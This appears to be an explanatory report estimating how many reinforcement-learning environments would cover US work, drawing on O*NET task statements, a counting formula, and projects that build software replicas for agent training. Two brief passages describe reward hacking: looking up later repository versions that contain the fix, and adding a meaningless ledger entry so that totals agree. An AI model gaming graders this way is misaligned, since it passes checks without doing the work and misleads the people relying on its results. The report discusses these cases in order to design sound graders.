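# Estimating how many training environments would cover the economy's work

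## What an environment is and why people count them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure rates the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model so that the kind of behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. Developers of AI agents (language models that act through software by opening files, running code and clicking buttons) increasingly do this training inside simulated workplaces, which the industry calls environments. One environment might be a working copy of a spreadsheet program containing a company's sales records. Another might be a software project and the tools a programmer would use to change it.

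AI developers, and the firms that build environments for them, want to know how many distinct environments it would take to train agents on most of the paid work in an economy, so that they can budget. Economists and policymakers want the number because it bears on which occupations agents could learn, and how soon. An estimate can start from an inventory of the work people do, such as the US government's O\*NET database, and then subtract from it and add to it in a series of steps. But "environment" currently has several meanings, and anyone counting environments has to choose one first.

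### Attempt, grade, update

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Patel and AJ, 2025) describes the training loop for GRPO, a common algorithm. The model makes anywhere from a few to hundreds of separate attempts at a problem, and each attempt gets a score. The software then changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the approaches that scored better more likely. The loop then repeats with another problem.

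The algorithm learns by comparing attempts, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves or never solves. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI. Several interviewees wanted a problem to yield at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested that a developer might drop a problem and move to harder ones once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore need a steady supply of new problems, though the software around the problems stays useful for longer.

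An *environment* is a resettable simulated setting of software, files, data and tools in which an agent acts during training. A *training task* is one instruction with a starting state and a grader, and it runs inside an environment. The *grader* is the program or model that scores the agent's attempt and so supplies the reward.

In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the environment is a clone of Excel. One training task is to make a pivot table (a kind of summary table) showing revenue by region from a raw dataset, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In another, based on a code repository, the environment supplies the operating system and the tools. The training task specifies a saved version of the project in which some tests fail because of a bug, and the grader reruns the tests to check the agent's fix. Where there is no test or reference solution, a second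 language model can grade the work against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

Graders are hard to get right. The interviewees put resistance to *reward hacking* first among the qualities of a good environment. A model hacks the reward when it earns the score without doing the work, for instance by looking up later versions of the repository, which already contain the fix. One founder said that checking for this takes "many many iterations". Making a training task therefore takes some engineering, and writing the instruction may be the easy part.

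### A count needs a unit

Barber and Denain report that a single environment for software that people operate through a screen, such as the Excel clone, might support hundreds of training tasks. A coding environment more often contains just one, since setting up a repository in a given state takes relatively little effort. Some practitioners use "environment" to mean a single container (a packaged, isolated computer setup) with one training task in it, while others use it to mean a collection of containers with many tasks.

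Research papers also define the term inconsistently. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of reinforcement learning environments, defines an environment by its possible states, the actions open to the agent, and the rule for how actions change the state. This definition leaves out the reward, so one environment can support an unlimited number of training tasks. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on training agents in particular capabilities, includes both the set of task instances and the reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines an environment broadly enough to fit all of these uses, as a dynamic system that simulates a real-world scenario and that models can interact with.

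This matters because the published totals aren't even roughly comparable. *RLVE* (2025) has 400 environments, each of which generates problems of one type, such as multiplication or sorting. *Agent World Model* (2026) reports 1,000 synthetic environments. The 100 "environment bundles" of *Envs-FORGE* (2026) are in effect 100 verified training tasks. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) lists about 120,000 training tasks for coding agents and elsewhere reports about 120,000 environments, which works out to one environment per task. *WorkGenesis* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts "units of work", each consisting of a work request, its reference files and a rubric. It has 20,000 of them, built from 65 O\*NET occupations, or about 300 per occupation.

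Grouping the 120,000 MiMo training tasks at 300 per environment, a plausible density for a software clone, would reduce the total to 400, the same as the *RLVE* suite. But most of the MiMo tasks are repairs to real software, while *RLVE* includes arithmetic and sorting problems, so the count would not measure how much work either collection represents.

Prices also raise doubts about whether environments are the right thing to count. Barber and Denain give about $20,000 for a replica of a website, around $300,000 for a high-quality replica of a complex product like Slack, and $200 to $2,000 for a training task. At those prices, 300 tasks for a $20,000 replica would cost $60,000 to $600,000, which is 3 to 30 times the price of the replica. Chakra Labs' *RL Environments are Worthless* similarly argues that AI labs are buying training tasks and that the environment is only a means of delivering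 them. Chakra Labs sells task design, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the prices support it for cheap replicas.

The environment is still the better unit for measuring breadth, though. An agent can't practise running a payroll inside a clone of Airbnb, however many training tasks somebody writes for the clone. The number of training tasks indicates how much practice an agent gets in each kind of work. Covering an economy is mainly a question of how many kinds of work it can practise, which the number of environments indicates, so it makes sense to count environments and treat the training tasks as their contents.

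### The inventory of work

O\*NET (Occupational Information Network) is a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. For each occupation, it lists *task statements*, single sentences that describe something workers in that occupation do. O\*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,838 of them in release 31.0, which O\*NET's *What's New?* (2026) dates to August 2026. The statements fall under broader categories of work activity.

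*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to judge, for every task statement, how feasible it would be to build an environment in which an AI could learn the work. It instructed the models to take the occupation into account because the same task can differ between occupations. For "Draft written correspondence", one of the paper's examples, a legal secretary's letters are routine and follow templates, while a chief executive's may carry high stakes. Either version of this one task statement could give rise to thousands of training tasks, such as writing a letter to chase a late payment or to decline a meeting. Nobody can tell from the inventory whether the secretary's letters and the executive's letters need two environments or one.

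### Two extreme answers

One view is that a limited number of broad environments would be enough, because what an agent learns in some of them carries over to work it never practised. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, defended a version of this in an early 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He draws an analogy with pretraining, the earlier phase in which a language model learns to predict text. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow body of literary writing and did not generalise well to other kinds of text. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. Amodei thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the pattern as it moves from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks, and says the aim is not to teach every possible skill. His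 argument still requires varied environments, as GPT-2 required varied text, but they don't have to match the economy's list of jobs item by item.

On the opposite view, each kind of work needs its own environment. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a dinner with a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the dinner said that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily train for it. Patel answers that nobody gains by building a training pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the laboratory's next small chore. Jobs are full of such chores, and they change from person to person and day to day. Taken literally, this goes further than one environment per kind of work, because it implies that no predefined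 list of environments would be long enough to automate even a single job.

Patel also treats the labs' own purchases as evidence, arguing that developers who expected broad generalisation would have little reason to pay to teach models Excel and slide-making. The inference is weak, because a developer who shared Amodei's view would also buy a wide assortment of environments for variety. Patel concedes that labs may have another motive, since building in fluency with common tools once may be more efficient than having every customer's copy of the model learn them again. Only experiments that measure transfer directly can distinguish between these explanations.

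Patel's forecasts have since changed a good deal. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, Patel predicted that AI would be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. That prediction depends on AI automating AI research, not on anyone finishing a catalogue of environments. Later that month, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel still called current models worse than humans at almost everything. Patel said they could solve Millennium Prize problems but not edit the podcast's videos, which is the same unevenness that prompted the earlier essay.

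In between lies a guess by Patel and AJ, who in 2025 expected labs to end up training across hundreds of specialised domains.

### The skeleton of an estimate

Both extremes, and everything between them, fit into one formula:

number of environments = (task statements × simulable share ÷ sharing factor) × firm multiplier + allowance for unlisted work

or, in letters, N = (T × s ÷ k) × f + u.

T is the number of task statements in the inventory, or in the part of it that accounts for most of the wages. The simulable share, s, is the fraction of those statements that describe work that can be simulated in software. The sharing factor, k, is the number of task statements one environment can cover. It can be large because many statements involve the same software and files, or because training on one kind of work improves an agent at another. The firm multiplier, f, allows for variants, since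 two companies may do the same work with different tools and rules. The last term, u, adds environments for work the inventory leaves out.

A rough calculation shows that the disagreement is over k, the number of task statements one environment can stand for. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's main model classified 43.9% of the task statements it scored as needing a physical body, which leaves about 56%. That share of the 18,838 statements in the current release is about 10,600. Leaving aside firms and unlisted work, covering them would take about 10,600 environments if every statement needs its own (k = 1), 106 if one environment can stand for 100 statements, and 11 if it can stand for 1,000.

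If each environment needs a $300,000 replica and 300 training tasks at $1,000 each, it costs $600,000. The total cost is then about $6.4 billion at the top of that range and under $7 million at the bottom. For comparison, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

The terms are not independent, either. If an agent that learns one company's expense rules can easily handle another company's, it needs few variants, so f stays close to 1. The same adaptability would probably help it move between kinds of work, which raises k. An optimistic estimate of one value should therefore usually go with an optimistic estimate of the other, so the plausible range for N is wider than it looks when only one of them varies.

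In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner asks where, beyond mathematics and coding, computers can grade answers to hard problems, and how far gains in those areas will spill over into other work. The formula accounts for spillover through k, and it rightly has no separate variable for automatic grading.

A lack of reliable graders lowers *coverage*, the share of work that the environments represent, but may hardly change N. Suppose there are 1,000 task statements about computer work, and reliable graders for only 600 of them. The other 400 kinds of work still exist, but agents have no direct training in them. Developers may still need nearly as many environments, because the same software can be used for work that is easy to grade and work that isn't. A firm's accountants might use one spreadsheet program both to reconcile accounts, which a grader can check, and to prepare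 a forecast that persuades the board, which is much harder to check. Developers need the spreadsheet environment even if they can grade only the reconciliation. Physical work drops out of both N and coverage, because nobody can build a software setting for it.

Better graders can even increase the number of environments needed, because they make it possible to train on work that was previously out of reach, some of which will need new settings. Patel and AJ give the example of more than 260 physicians who wrote rubrics so that models could judge answers to healthcare questions. Some work may also be covered without environments of its own. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already sees substantial generalisation from work that graders can verify to work that they can't. An estimate therefore has to give both the number of environments and the share of work they cover, since three hundred environments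 might cover 80% of wages or only 40%.

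## Choosing a unit: occupations, activities or task statements

The estimate starts from T, the number of task statements. O\*NET also divides work into about a thousand occupations, about two thousand detailed activities and several coarser categories, and an estimate could start from any of them. The choice matters because planning one environment per occupation assumes that a single environment can stand for about 20 task statements, before looking at any evidence on how much work can share a setting.

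### Two ways of sorting the same work

O\*NET sorts its task statements by occupation and by type of activity. Each statement belongs to exactly one occupation. The occupations are based on the Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), the US government's system for classifying jobs, which has 23 major groups such as Office and Administrative Support.

A *detailed work activity* groups similar task statements from different occupations. O\*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* places each detailed activity under exactly one intermediate work activity, and each intermediate activity under exactly one general one. But a task statement can have several detailed activities. O\*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* lists 24,087 links between statements and detailed activities, or about 1.3 per statement.

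| Level | Number of units | Task statements per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Major group | 23 (22 with task statements) | 856 |
| Occupation with task statements | 923 | 20 |
| General work activity | 41 | 459 |
| Intermediate work activity | 332 | 57 |
| Detailed work activity | 2,087 | 9 |
| Task statement | 18,838 | 1 |

The number of statements comes from O\*NET release 31.0, the latest at the start of December 2026. The activity counts come from release 30.3, from May. The last column divides 18,838 by the number of units. It slightly understates the average number of statements per activity because some statements belong to more than one.

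That column also gives the sharing factor built into each unit, so a value of k applies only to the unit it was estimated for. Suppose one environment can stand for 100 task statements. Dividing the 18,838 statements by 100 gives 188 environments. Dividing the 2,087 detailed activities by the same 100 gives 21, which is too low because each activity already groups about nine statements on average. The right divisor for detailed activities would be about 11.

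### Where the statements come from

O\*NET surveys workers about their own jobs, reaching them through a sample of business establishments. For some occupations it surveys experts instead. In its request for federal approval of the survey, O\*NET (2024) increased both the samples and the use of experts to make up for declining response rates. Release 31.0 has data from workers or experts for 912 occupations.

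The respondents say whether each statement applies to their job, rate its importance from 1 to 5, and choose one of seven frequency categories, the highest of which is "hourly or more". A statement's relevance is the percentage of respondents who say it applies. O\*NET labels a statement "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3, and "supplemental" otherwise.

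O\*NET drops statements with very low relevance from an occupation's list. O\*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that release 29.0 raised the minimum from 10% to 25%. The change affected 466 statements in 228 occupations, in addition to the 80 occupations whose ratings O\*NET was already updating. So T depends partly on an editorial threshold and can fall even when no job has changed. O\*NET's *Emerging Tasks* also lists 338 new or revised statements that O\*NET has not yet included in a survey.

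Occupational analysts, rather than the workers, update the links between task statements and detailed activities, and they do so to describe work. Two statements under the same activity may still need different software and different graders, so it would be a mistake to treat the 2,087 activities as 2,087 shareable environments.

Handel (2016), in *Stärken und Grenzen des O\*NET-Models*, found the wording of O\*NET's survey items and response options often vague or overly complex, but also found that the items correlate with wages in generally sensible ways. This gives more reason to trust comparisons between occupations than the rating of a single statement.

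### Why published totals differ

Papers that use O\*NET report different numbers of task statements, mainly because some statements have no ratings. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, who weighted statements by importance when averaging them within occupations, used 17,951 of the 18,797 statements in release 30.0, covering 894 occupations. Release 30.3 had 18,796 statements.

The ratings file explains the gap. It has nine rows for each statement: one for relevance, one for importance and seven for the frequency categories. The version of O\*NET's *Task Ratings* that covers 894 occupations has 161,559 rows, or 17,951 statements. Release 31.0 covers 911 occupations and has 165,780 rows, or 18,420 statements. Repeating the exercise today would therefore mean scoring 469 more statements, mostly because of O\*NET's survey schedule.

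The number of occupations varies for a similar reason. O\*NET classifies 1,016 occupations but collects data on only 923 of them. The other 93 are mostly military occupations and catch-all titles such as "Managers, All Other". *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) uses the figure of 1,016 to compare tests of AI agents with the US labour market.

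These differences have little effect on an estimate. Going from 17,951 statements to 18,838 adds about 5%, while the plausible values of k differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Filtering the statements changes the total far more. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, kept only statements that describe computer-compatible work done at least monthly, which left 2,131 statements in 287 occupations. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 statements that involve computer use, in 743 occupations. Both totals are legitimate, but using either as T in the formula and then multiplying by the simulable share s would remove the physical work twice.

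### One statement at every level

For example, one task statement for bookkeeping clerks in O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* is "Reconcile records of bank transactions." This means comparing the firm's own ledger with the bank's statement and accounting for every difference.

Suppose the ledger shows $48,200 and the bank shows $50,150. The bank has not yet paid a $2,000 cheque the firm has written, and the clerk has not yet recorded a $50 bank fee. Subtracting the cheque from the bank's figure and the fee from the ledger's gives $48,150 for both.

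An environment for this statement would need an accounting program containing a ledger, along with bank statements and supporting documents such as receipts and fee notices. A developer could produce hundreds of training tasks by changing the month and planting different errors. The grader would have to check both the balance and the corrections against the right answers, because an agent could make the totals agree by adding a meaningless $1,950 entry to the ledger.

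Even here, the developer has to supply many missing details. The statement gives the type of record and what to do with it, but not which accounting program the clerk uses, whether there are 30 transactions or 30,000, or whether the firm lets clerks write off a difference of a few cents. Those choices determine how hard the training task is and what counts as a correct answer.

One level up, the corresponding detailed activity in O\*NET's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* is "Reconcile records of sales or other financial transactions," which no longer mentions a bank. This could mean matching a shop's till receipts to its cash, or a card company's payments to a hotel's invoices. An environment for the whole activity would need sales systems and payment reports as well as ledgers. One style of grader could probably still work, since the agent always matches two sets of records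 and explains what is left over. But the standard of quality would vary, because an auditor may care a great deal about a missing 40 cents that a café might ignore.

Each intermediate activity contains about six detailed activities. The bookkeepers' list also includes calculating financial data and verifying the accuracy of transactional data. A category broad enough to combine activities like these with reconciliation would no longer specify what the work produces, which could be a single number, a corrected record or a list of discrepancies. The environment might still be one simulated accounts office, but each product would need its own grader.

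Among the 41 general activities, the best fit is "Processing Information", which includes compiling, coding, calculating and verifying data of any kind, not just financial data. A laboratory technician tabulating test results and a librarian cataloguing books both process information, but they wouldn't use the same files and tools as the bookkeeper. Covering this unit would therefore require a large collection of environments.

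Grouping tasks by occupation keeps the setting that activities discard, but it doesn't identify a particular piece of work. Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks work in an office with an accounting program and a set of customers and suppliers, and O\*NET's *Occupation keyword search* shows them issuing invoices, answering questions about accounts and compiling reports. An environment for the occupation would need email, a banking site and the firm's policies, along with a different grader for almost every kind of training task.

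Some developers do build at this scale. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink mention startups that create whole virtual workplaces, with an inbox, a Slack account, coding tools and a browser, to automate an entire office job. But such a workplace does not cover the part of a bookkeeper's job that involves handling cash and cheques.

The major group Office and Administrative Support puts bookkeepers together with data entry keyers, legal secretaries and order clerks. They may all use email and spreadsheets. Those shared tools are a reason to count software, which is a separate approach, but they don't help in deciding what the agent should practise.

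### Statements differ greatly in size

Task statements are the most specific unit O\*NET has, but they aren't equal portions of work. "Reconcile records of bank transactions" describes one procedure. Another statement for the same occupation covers a sequence in which the clerk collects figures from cashiers, checks and balances the receipts, and sends the money to the bank. A third covers statistical, financial, accounting and auditing reports on matters from cash receipts to profits and losses. A developer could reasonably build one environment for the reconciliation but need half a dozen graders for the reports, one for each type.

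Other statements barely describe separate pieces of work. Voorhees Center's *43 3031.00 Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a profile based on O\*NET data from 2022, lists "Comply with federal, state, and company policies, procedures, and regulations" among the occupation's statements. A clerk complies while doing other work, such as issuing an invoice or recording a payment, so this statement is best treated as a condition that graders apply to other training tasks. The profile also includes a statement about operating calculators, typewriters and copy machines, which only lists equipment.

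Counting statements equally is misleading in cases like these. An environment for bank reconciliation would cover 20% of the five statements just described (reconciliation, deposits, reports, compliance and office machines). An environment for the reports would also cover 20%, although it would contain several times as much work. A developer who wanted to reach a high percentage with little effort would build for the small statements first.

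Weighting by O\*NET's ratings doesn't solve this. In the 2022 data, compliance scores 91 out of 100 for importance and the office machines score 89, and workers use the machines "hourly or more". Those are sensible answers to the survey's questions, but neither importance nor frequency measures how many different things the work involves or how long it takes, since an hourly task might take only thirty seconds.

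Task statements vary just as widely between occupations. Shao and colleagues cite one for marketing managers about compiling lists that describe products or services, and one for credit analysts about studying financial statements to decide how risky a loan would be. They break the second down into data analysis, risk evaluation and decision-making, but it counts as one statement, like the first.

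With nearly 19,000 statements, some of this unevenness should average out. It would average out completely only if big and small statements were equally common in work that developers can build for and work that they can't, which seems unlikely. A task is easier to grade if its statement describes one procedure with one product than if it includes a dozen kinds of report, so the statements that environments cover will tend to be the smaller ones. Coverage by count would then overstate the amount of work covered, though no one appears to have measured by how much.

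### Which unit to use

Occupations are the natural unit for anything to do with money, since the government publishes employment and wages by occupation. Wang and colleagues could link these figures directly to O\*NET because both datasets use SOC codes. But an occupation is too mixed to be a good unit for designing environments. Shao and colleagues rejected it for their survey of workers on the grounds that tasks within a profession vary a lot and depend heavily on context.

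General activities cut across occupations, so they suit questions about skills that might carry over from one job to another. But they make coverage far too easy to achieve. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 benchmarks (collections of test tasks for AI agents) to O\*NET, and counted a category as covered if any test example fell into it. The benchmarks covered 13 of 23 major occupational groups (56.5%) and 35 of 41 general activities (85.4%).

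The same tests thus miss nearly half of the economy's domains or cover almost everything, depending on the unit. Large units exaggerate the coverage of small collections in particular. Wang and colleagues' sample from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, had only nine examples but covered 21.7% of the domains, even though nine projects make up far less than a fifth of the work people do.

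Detailed activities are a stronger candidate. There are few enough to inspect by hand, and they merge many task statements that differ only in wording. Shao and colleagues chose task statements over isolated, low-level activities such as "track goods or materials", because statements reflect people's actual responsibilities and the workflows that agents would take over. This is a strong argument for designing environments around statements, since tracking goods in a hospital pharmacy involves different records, rules and consequences for missing items than tracking them in a timber yard. Only the statement and its occupation preserve that information.

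Task statements are therefore the better starting point, provided that somebody checks a sample of them. For each statement in the sample, the checker tries to write down the files an agent would start with, the tools it would use, what it would produce and how a grader would score the result. If the checker can't specify a grader without first choosing among many different products, the unit is too broad and needs splitting. The bookkeepers' reports would fail this check, as would all 41 general activities.

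Units can also be too narrow. One task statement for bookkeepers covers preparing bank deposits, and another covers receiving, recording and banking cash, checks and vouchers. The two would need nearly identical files, tools and graders, so counting an environment for each would be double counting. Near-duplicates also occur between occupations, where they are harder to spot. The sharing factor k accounts for these overlaps.

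## Counting software applications instead of tasks

The bookkeepers' two statements about banking money would need the same accounting program, and so would bank reconciliation. One way to avoid counting an environment for each is to count software applications instead, by listing the programs people use at work and building a training version of each. Two large projects from 2026 did this and ended up with 200 and 110 applications, far fewer than the 18,838 task statements, but neither number is an estimate of how many applications would be enough.

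### Why builders count this way

Much of the effort of making an environment goes into getting the software to run properly. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents do this using three setup scripts. The first installs the application, the second configures it and loads realistic data, and the third prepares the starting state for a particular training task. An application's training tasks share the first two scripts, so a new training task needs only a starting state, an instruction and a grader. The system also saves its progress after each stage. Restoring a snapshot of a running machine takes about 3 seconds, while rebooting from a saved disk takes 2 to 5 minutes.

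Aggarwal and colleagues got 12,103 training tasks from 200 applications, or about 60 per application. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) got 32,112 tasks from 110 applications, or about 290 each. Most of their applications are mocks, which are simplified imitations of real websites. A script can replace a mock's contents without changing its code, so the same mail program can open with an empty inbox, a few threads about a project deadline, or a huge backlog.

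Applications are a sensible unit for a builder's budget because the builder pays to install each one only once. But the number of applications may not be a good measure of how much work the environments cover.

### Attributing GDP to software

Aggarwal and colleagues wanted to build the software that supports the most economic activity, so they needed a dollar figure for each application. They began with the wage bill (employment times mean wage) of each of 894 O\*NET occupations. They multiplied this by the national ratio of total compensation to wages, then by the ratio of GDP to total compensation, so that the occupations' figures add up to US GDP. Both ratios are the same for every occupation, so this scaling doesn't affect the ranking, but it credits each occupation with a share of the economy's profits in proportion to its wages, whatever industry its workers are in.

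The next step was to build a catalogue of applications. A language model named the categories of software that each occupation uses, without choosing from a fixed list. This gave about six categories per occupation and, after merging, about 1,400 distinct ones. Models then listed the products in each category, and further checks removed products that were in the wrong category or didn't exist. About 16,600 applications remained, or roughly 12 per category.

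The formula divides each occupation's GDP among these applications:

GDP of an application = sum over occupations of (occupation's GDP × computer share × category share × product share)

The computer share is the fraction of the occupation's work that involves computers. The category share is the fraction of that computer work done with one category of software, such as spreadsheets, and the product share is the fraction of that category's work done with one application.

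In a hypothetical economy, only two occupations use Excel. Total wages are $10 trillion, total compensation is $12 trillion and GDP is $24 trillion, so each occupation's wage bill is multiplied by 1.2 to convert wages to compensation and then by 2 to convert compensation to GDP, or 2.4 in all.

| Step (invented figures) | Bookkeepers | Sales managers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment × mean wage | 1,000,000 × $50,000 = $50 billion | 500,000 × $100,000 = $50 billion |
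| Scaled to GDP (× 2.4) | $120 billion | $120 billion |
| Computer share | 80%, leaving $96 billion | 50%, leaving $60 billion |
| Spreadsheets' share | 25%, leaving $24 billion | 10%, leaving $6 billion |
| Excel's share of spreadsheets | 75%, leaving $18 billion | 50%, leaving $3 billion |

The category shares and the product shares must each add up to one, so the formula assigns each dollar of computer work to a single application, even when the work needs several at once. Excel's total of $21 billion is therefore not the value of the work an agent could do if it mastered Excel.

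The wage data come from official statistics, but a language model with web search estimated the category and product shares. It also set the computer share, within bounds based on O\*NET's ratings of the importance and level of computer use in each occupation. These ratings don't measure how much of the work happens on a computer. Because the three shares are multiplied together, setting each a fifth too high makes the result 73% too high. Aggarwal and colleagues present the figures as a reasonable ranking of which software matters more, not as precise dollar amounts, and they ask others not to cite their ranking of products.

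### From 16,600 applications to 200

Most of the catalogue can't be used for training, because a builder must be able to run many isolated copies of an application and reset them at will. Aggarwal and colleagues used a language model to check each product for barriers to access, and rejected about 8,600. More than half of those require an account from an employer or other organisation, most of the rest require a free online account, and about 660 need special hardware. They also excluded products that are available only for payment or as a trial, that don't run on Windows, Linux or Android, or that have no graphical interface. This left about 3,400 products, a fifth of the catalogue.

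These filters select for convenience rather than the value of the work. They also remove command-line tools, even though language models can use them without looking at a screen.

When an important product failed the filters, the closest alternative that passed replaced it. The Bloomberg Terminal, a financial data service to which the formula attributes $79.5 billion of GDP, was one product that needed replacing. The full selection of about 488 products involved about 429 substitutions, so it consists largely of substitutes.

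The selection had 500 slots, in tiers:

- 100 for the applications with the highest GDP
- 100 for healthcare, education, protective services and transportation
- 100 for engineering, computing and science
- 116 shared out in rotation among the 22 civilian major groups of the SOC
- 44 for software specific to one occupation or domain
- 40 for categories of software still missing

Only a fifth of the slots went to applications chosen for economic value alone, and the rest were largely for breadth. Aggarwal and colleagues then built 200 applications, as many as their computing budget allowed. A bug in the selection code caused 53 of the 200 to be included when they should have been left for the full set.

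Aggarwal and colleagues don't report how much GDP the 200 applications account for, even in the appendix that explains the selection. Their data would allow a rough estimate of the share, by dividing the total GDP attributed to the 200 by the total for the whole catalogue. This would require deciding whether a free spreadsheet program should be credited with the GDP attributed to Excel. Because there are so many substitutions, the result could depend mostly on that decision.

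### Weighting by usage instead of wages

Wang, Lu and colleagues also started from the SOC, but they used a small set of rules to match its major groups to software categories instead of working through 894 occupations. Legal occupations, for example, correspond to document signing, case management and legal research. They then weighted the categories using the Anthropic Economic Index, which they describe as a source of software-usage frequencies estimated from logs of agent traffic, and left out categories with less than about 1% of the weighted usage. They built 94 mock web applications this way and added 16 desktop applications for work such as office documents and image editing.

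Usage weights favour work that people already give to AI, whereas wage weights favour work that employers pay a lot for, whether or not AI is used for it yet. The 1% cutoff could also exclude a large share of total usage. If 50 categories each had 0.6% of usage, the cutoff would exclude 30%. The finished list has ten social media and publishing sites but only two clearly medical applications, a patient records system and a medical image viewer.

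The mapping has 14 rows, one of which, "Government and Civil Service", isn't an SOC major group. Nine of the 22 civilian groups are missing, including construction, production and healthcare support. Leaving out construction may be reasonable in a collection of office software, since so much of the work is physical. The match for transportation and material moving is harder to defend. The table pairs that group with booking, travel planning and e-commerce, but those are sites where a passenger books a train, while a freight dispatcher needs to know which lorry is free and how many hours its driver has left.

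### An application for every group

Aggarwal and colleagues state on their project page that their collection covers all 22 civilian groups, and the tiers made sure that each group had some software. They checked coverage by having a language model name an occupation that would perform each training task and assign that occupation to a group. A group therefore counts as covered if somebody in it might plausibly do one of the tasks.

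This standard is very easy to meet. The free spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc supplies sample tasks for four groups by itself: a baker scales up a cookie recipe, a groundskeeper builds a plant-watering tracker, an administrative assistant tracks warranties, and a brewer calculates alcohol content. The groundskeeper's tracker is legitimate work, but an agent that could build one would have learned almost nothing about groundskeeping.

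The browser tasks are even weaker. A sommelier sets up Chrome on a wine cellar's computer, starting with its bookmarks, a prepress technician configures it to handle large graphics files securely, and a ship's officer configures it for a slow satellite connection. These tasks count towards food preparation and serving, production, and transportation respectively, but all three are IT support. Changing the job title in an instruction adds a group to the total without adding much new work for the agent to practise.

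Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues used a more demanding method to compare 43 benchmarks with O\*NET, sorting 72,342 individual test examples by both domain and skill. They found that the examples were heavily concentrated in computer and mathematical work. A list of applications with a tick beside each occupational group would not show this concentration.

### Work that needs several applications

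Counting applications can also cause the opposite error, splitting one piece of work into several. To reconcile a bank account, a bookkeeper might need an accounting program, the bank's website and an email program for asking a colleague about an unexplained payment. An agent could train in a separate environment for each and still get no practice at carrying a figure from one to another or noticing when their figures don't match.

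In *CUA-GYM*, 38% of the training tasks involve more than one application. The builders had set a minimum of 35% in advance, so the figure is weak evidence of how common such work is in real offices. But the tasks do show that a shared pool of applications can support work across several of them, provided that the builder makes the applications available together.

Training on a particular application may also reward something an employer doesn't care about. In an interactive version of their paper, Aggarwal and colleagues describe an agent that had to write a psychology experiment in the program PsychoPy but wrote the script through a command line instead. The output was correct, but the grader reduced the score to zero because the agent hadn't used PsychoPy. That rule makes sense if the aim is to teach PsychoPy, but a psychologist who just wanted the experiment would probably have been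 satisfied with the script.

### Substitutes and mocks

Aggarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how well performance on a free alternative predicts performance on the commercial product. The interactive version lists LibreOffice Calc as the replacement for Excel and Firefox for Chrome, although some of the paper's sample tasks use Excel and Chrome themselves.

*OpenApps* (2025) gives some reason for caution, because agents' success rates differed considerably between versions of the same application. The experiment tested seven agents on the same tasks in more than 10,000 runs, varying the applications' content and appearance in eight ways. Moving to a different product also changes menus and features, so it could well affect success rates more, though newer agents may cope better than those of 2025.

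Another problem is that mocks reproduce only part of the original application. Those in *CUA-GYM* have no sign-in process, and they replace features such as payments and live notifications with simple stand-ins that give predictable results. The median mock has about 5,700 lines of code and 14 page routes. The largest has only about 13,000 lines, even though the collection includes versions of Amazon's cloud console and SAP, a suite for running large companies. SAP and the property listings site Zillow each count as one application.

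### What the totals imply about sharing

Roughly 10,600 O\*NET task statements describe work that doesn't need a physical body. Dividing 10,600 by the number of applications gives k, the number of statements a builder would have to assume one environment can stand for, if one environment per application is to cover all of this work.

| What is counted | Number | Implied k |
|---|---|---|
| All products in the *Gym-Anything* catalogue | 16,600 | 0.6 |
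| Products that pass the filters | 3,400 | 3 |
| Software categories | 1,400 | 8 |
| Full *Gym-Anything* selection | 488 | 22 |
| *Gym-Anything* applications built | 200 | 53 |
| *CUA-GYM* applications | 110 | 96 |

The catalogue contains more products than there are task statements about non-physical work, because many products do the same job for different customers. The firm multiplier f already accounts for companies using different tools, so counting every product and then applying f would count that variation twice. Software categories are therefore a better starting point than individual products.

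Even 1,400 categories wouldn't correspond one-to-one with environments. The baker and the brewer share a category but need different data and graders, while the bookkeeper needs several categories. The categories are more useful for describing what each task requires. For each task statement in a sample, an estimator can list the categories of software it needs and the kind of data that software must contain. Statements with the same list might be able to share an environment, and the average number that share one gives a first estimate of k.

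## Weighting tasks by the wages paid for them

Two task statements can require the same software but represent very different amounts of paid work. The two-thirds of US occupations whose workers earn the least in total account for only about a tenth of all wages, so counting the occupations covered can greatly overstate how much paid work the environments cover. An estimator can avoid this by weighting each task statement by the wages paid for it, in dollars.

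### Dividing up a wage bill

Official statistics give employment and mean wages for each occupation but not for each task statement, so the estimator has to divide the occupation's wage bill using O\*NET's ratings:

weight of a statement = employment × mean wage × (statement's score ÷ total score of all the occupation's statements)

A simple score is the statement's importance multiplied by its average frequency category. Coverage is then the total weight of the statements that the environments represent, divided by the total weight of all statements.

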